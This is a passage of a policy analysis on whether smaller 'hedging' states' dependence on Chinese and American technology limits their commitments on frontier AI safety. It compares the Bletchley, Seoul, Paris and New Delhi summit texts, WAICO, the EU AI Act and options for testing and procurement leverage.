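Unwillingness can result from dependence. A finance minister who needs another loan from Beijing may quietly discourage an inquiry into Huawei, and there would be no record of a threat. Bundled procurement can also leave a ministry without its own engineers, so it does not know which questions to ask. Outsiders cannot easily tell these cases from indifference. One possible test is whether a government places similar limits on Chinese and Western systems. If it restricts only the Western system, dependence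 on China becomes a better explanation.

Serbia's new majority will provide a simpler test. Without buying new cameras, it can require the ministry to publish the contract, give the data protection commissioner access to the servers and forbid live face matching. If Huawei or a Chinese lender obstructs any of this, that will be the first direct evidence that dependence prevents oversight.

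## Does dependence limit commitments on frontier AI safety?

A police force that uses Huawei depends on the company for cameras, a control-room platform and sometimes a loan. Dependence on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is different. Ministries, companies and citizens mostly use these models over the internet and pay a developer or a cloud company for access. The developer can change the model at short notice, and no single contract covers a country's use. Serbia could replace every Huawei camera and still depend on foreign frontier AI as much as before.

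### Models, chips and cloud

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent and all other countries the remaining 10 per cent. The gap between the United States and China is smaller in models. Brookings cites a South Korean ministry's count of notable models from 2025, which lists 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

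Rich middle powers cannot easily escape dependence on foreign technology. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is developing its own models for robots and industry, but plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Mistral, the leading French developer, relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers. Chatham House concludes that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence but can gain some control.

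A government's ability to cut off foreign users also depends on how the developer releases its model. A closed model runs on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partner, so the developer's government can order the developer to stop serving foreigners, as Washington did with Anthropic in June 2026. Users of an open-weight model download the files and run them on their own machines, and nobody can take the files back.

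Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on July's AI conference in Shanghai, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the models' popularity a rare opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. She also mentions speculation that rising training costs and safety risks will push Chinese companies to stop giving their best models away. A country that had built its services on free Chinese models would then keep the old versions but might have to pay for new ones.

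A hedging state that buys Chinese cameras has a Chinese supplier and faces European expectations about how to use them. In frontier AI, its main suppliers are usually American and the cheap alternative is Chinese. The EU has few frontier developers and regulates products that mostly come from elsewhere, so the state is mainly hedging between American and Chinese suppliers.

### The four summit texts

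Governments have discussed frontier AI at four summits, in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies that reflect them. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed more specifically that a model would pose a severe risk if, for example, it could give terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight. They also intended to develop thresholds for such risks with companies.

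The Paris statement of February 2025, with about 60 signatories, gave more attention to access, jobs and energy use, and treated safety as one aim among several. The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) notes that the United States did not sign it.

In February 2026, 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The endorsers "take note" of several voluntary tools and recognise the importance of security and of industry-led voluntary measures. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it does not commit governments to anything specific on frontier models.

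| Signatory | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Safety-institute network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | No | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
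| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Serbia and Kazakhstan signed only the two later texts, which contain the weakest commitments on frontier risks. This is weak evidence of their views, because the British and South Korean hosts of the earlier summits invited a limited number of governments. Hedging states are probably not the reason the texts became vaguer. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said there that the Trump administration totally rejects global governance of AI. The United States has most of the computing power, and a text it will endorse while it holds that position cannot contain much.

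Companies made more precise promises than governments did. In Seoul, 16 developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. One was G42, the Emirati group whose subsidiary Presight now runs Astana's camera network. G42's promise covers its frontier models but not how the police in Astana use their cameras.

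### Kenya and the network of safety institutes

Kenya is the only one of the five hedging states in the international network of AI safety institutes, and Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* notes that it is the only African member. The network began in November 2024, and its other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

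Members of the International AI Safety Network do not have to test or regulate anything. At their first meeting they agreed on six principles for assessing risk, including transparency and reproducibility, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their first shared guidance, completed in July 2026. The guidance covers how independent evaluators can choose benchmarks, keep settings comparable and get a model to show its full abilities. Kenya therefore gains methods and contacts, but the guidance gives no government a right to examine a model.

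Kenya also signed the agreement that founded WAICO, according to Magliveras (2026). Kenya is the clearest example of a state that has joined both sides' work on AI safety, and it does not seem to have given up anything to do so.

Kenyan officials also have access to evidence from outside both camps. Kimaiyo (2026) reports in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that policymakers and academics discussed the findings of the International AI Safety Report at Daystar University in September 2026. According to China Daily, more than 100 experts contributed to the report, nominated or supported by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China.

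### What WAICO and Chinese developers promise

Magliveras reports that Article 2 of the WAICO agreement commits members to address AI risks together and to promote safe and trustworthy AI. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian uses and lists aligning members' governance rules and technical standards as one of its functions. Members must pay annual contributions, but in Magliveras's account they take on no duty to test or restrict models.

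The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), held in Shanghai in July, is more explicit about frontier risks than the declaration that the EU and the United States endorsed in New Delhi. It states that AI must always remain under human control, and that the world's leading companies should develop it prudently, fit their models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, should have clear limits on what they may decide, and that people should be able to trace what they did. But a chair's statement summarises a meeting, and no government signed it.

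At the conference, Xi Jinping warned of "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies tells DigiChina that this is Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. She says China's leaders may not mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a subtle but meaningful shift in Beijing's position as Chinese models approach the frontier, but says China still concentrates on the safety of applications and imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

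Chinese developers have made voluntary promises too. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) summarises a document that Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others signed in December 2024. The document encourages companies to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, be more transparent and do safety research.

### The AI Act's duties for developers

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these texts because it puts binding duties on developers. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations poses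 systemic risk. Developers of open-weight models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

The EU's code of practice sets out how to comply. It is voluntary, as Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* explains, and a developer can choose to show compliance in another way. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* describes the procedure for major decisions such as a new release. The developer first identifies the risks, paying special attention to four:

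- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

The developer then analyses each risk, for instance by testing the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the model is riskier than those already on the European market, the developer may have to involve outside evaluators.

These duties fall on developers, wherever they are based, and require nothing of the Serbian government. People in Serbia may still benefit. Frontier models, unlike camera systems, are so expensive to make that developers rarely build a separate one for the EU, so the tests they run to meet EU rules usually cover the model people use in Serbia too. But Serbia has no say in the process. Developers report to the European Commission, and a company can avoid the duties for a model by staying out of the EU market or releasing the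 model elsewhere first.

### Do buyers avoid criticising their suppliers?

Reliance on American models does not seem to stop states from supporting AI initiatives that the United States rejects. Serbia, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Kenya signed the Paris statement although the United States did not, and the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI despite American opposition.

This is only modest evidence, because a state gives up little by supporting a panel or a general statement. A better test would be whether it criticises a particular company's safety record or asks a supplier state to restrain its developers. The four summit texts contain no criticism of a named company or government, so they cannot provide this test.

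The United States may also be discouraging other governments from disagreeing with it. In the reported wording of its draft letter, the State Department objects only to membership of rival initiatives, but a government that received the letter might still conclude that criticism was unwise. Officials who decide to stay quiet leave no record, so diplomats' accounts would be better evidence of this effect than signatures.

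### Who can test the models?

The US government has unusually good access to frontier models. Tanner and colleagues report that under a June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The American standards agency's AI centre also has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Serbia and Kazakhstan do not belong to the network through which governments share testing methods.

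A government without such agreements can still learn a lot by testing models already on sale. Suppose a Serbian ministry wants to know whether a chatbot reveals personal data in 1 per cent of conversations. If it does, about 300 test conversations would give the ministry a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak, because the probability of 300 clean conversations is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The ministry doesn't need a supercomputer for this, but it does need staff who speak Serbian and can write realistic questions.

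Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is much harder. It takes specialists and often a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which only the developer can provide. Customers also get access only after release, when any dangerous capability is already available to the public.

A state that depends on Chinese open-weight models may be better able to check them than one that depends on closed American models. A university in Astana can download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and test the same version for as long as it likes. The developer of a closed American model may update or suspend it during testing, and the June 2026 suspension would have interrupted any outside evaluation of the two models it affected. But anyone else can also download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, so easier testing comes with a greater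 risk of misuse.

Lack of access limits what hedging states can verify, especially about unreleased closed models, but it is a weaker excuse for not testing the products their own ministries buy.

### Whose definition of safety?

A state could also depend on a supplier for its idea of what counts as safe. The best example of changing vocabulary comes from the United States, not China. Washington removed "safety" from the name of its own AI institute in June 2025. In December the international network of AI safety institutes also dropped the word, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American preferences probably played a part, although Britain had already replaced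 "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name. Kenya, the member with the least computing power of its own, had joined a year earlier, when the network was still named for safety.

A new name does not show that Kenyan officials changed their minds. If a country had adopted a supplier's definition, its laws or procurement rules would copy the supplier's list of risks and leave out others. Kazakhstan's AI law is evidence against such copying, since several of its prohibitions resemble the EU's even though the country buys from China and has joined American initiatives.

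WAICO could become a channel for Chinese definitions because it is supposed to align members' rules and standards, but its decision procedure gives smaller members some protection. According to Magliveras, its council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could then pass a decision, even if China opposed it.

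However, the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, and China and Russia have already approved it. One more state could be enough to start the organisation, and the first few members may then write the council's rules of procedure and its early plans. If Serbia's new majority waits, it could have less influence over what WAICO means by safe AI. Staying out avoids the problem but leaves other states to define the term.

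### What buyers could demand

Dependence also gives buyers bargaining power, because suppliers want their money. Brookings makes the largest proposal for using it. Europe, Japan and South Korea would commit a fixed share of public purchasing in areas such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and open their tenders to one another's companies. Suppliers could then raise money against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did with its first customers. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, 200 times the €10 billion of public money on offer for the EU's planned AI computing centres.

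Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, bases the argument more on supply chains than on spending. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for advanced chips, and Germany and South Korea purified about 69 per cent of China's silicon. Liu argues that small coalitions of such countries could use these positions to bargain collectively. CERRE recommends a broader partnership in which the EU and middle powers such as Canada, Japan and Singapore develop a common approach to AI governance as an alternative to the American and Chinese models.

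These proposals mainly seek secure supply and economic independence. To affect frontier safety, a coalition would have to make safety a condition of trade, for example by refusing to buy from developers that do not admit independent evaluators. Retaliation is a serious risk. Brookings expects that Washington might respond with licence conditions on chips or stricter terms in cloud contracts. Leverage can also weaken over time, as Liu's own example shows. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up domestic suppliers.

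Poorer hedging states would have little weight in such a coalition. If Serbia's government spent the same share of GDP on purchases as EU authorities do, it would spend about €11 billion, roughly half a per cent of the EU total. Brookings also proposes that members get access in proportion to their contributions, which would favour countries with chips, money or large markets. Kazakhstan could offer minerals and energy, but Kenya and Serbia have less to offer.

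Pooled testing suits them better, because a small state can use a shared result without paying for the whole test. Several projects could support it:

- The South-East Asian countries' digital trade pact, which covers Malaysia, is to include shared testing facilities and common safeguards for high-impact models, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).
- Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes research on assessing loss of control and on secure infrastructure for evaluations, which could let outsiders test a model without receiving its files.
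- At the UN dialogue in July, António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a transcript from the United Nations.

Governments may not want this enough to pay for it. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before that dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. For many governments, the urgent problem is getting access to good AI. A coalition would have a better chance of attracting poorer states if it offered them cheaper models in return for common safety tests than if it offered only tests.

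A single ministry can also ask for safety terms in its own contracts. Serbia's health ministry, for example, could require an AI supplier to share its test results, permit independent testing in Serbian, report serious failures and let the ministry move its data to another model. A large American developer might refuse to negotiate with such a small customer, but a local company that resells access to several models would have more reason to agree. Brookings warns that switching suppliers becomes harder as data accumulates in a supplier's system and staff learn its tools, so a ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs its first contract.
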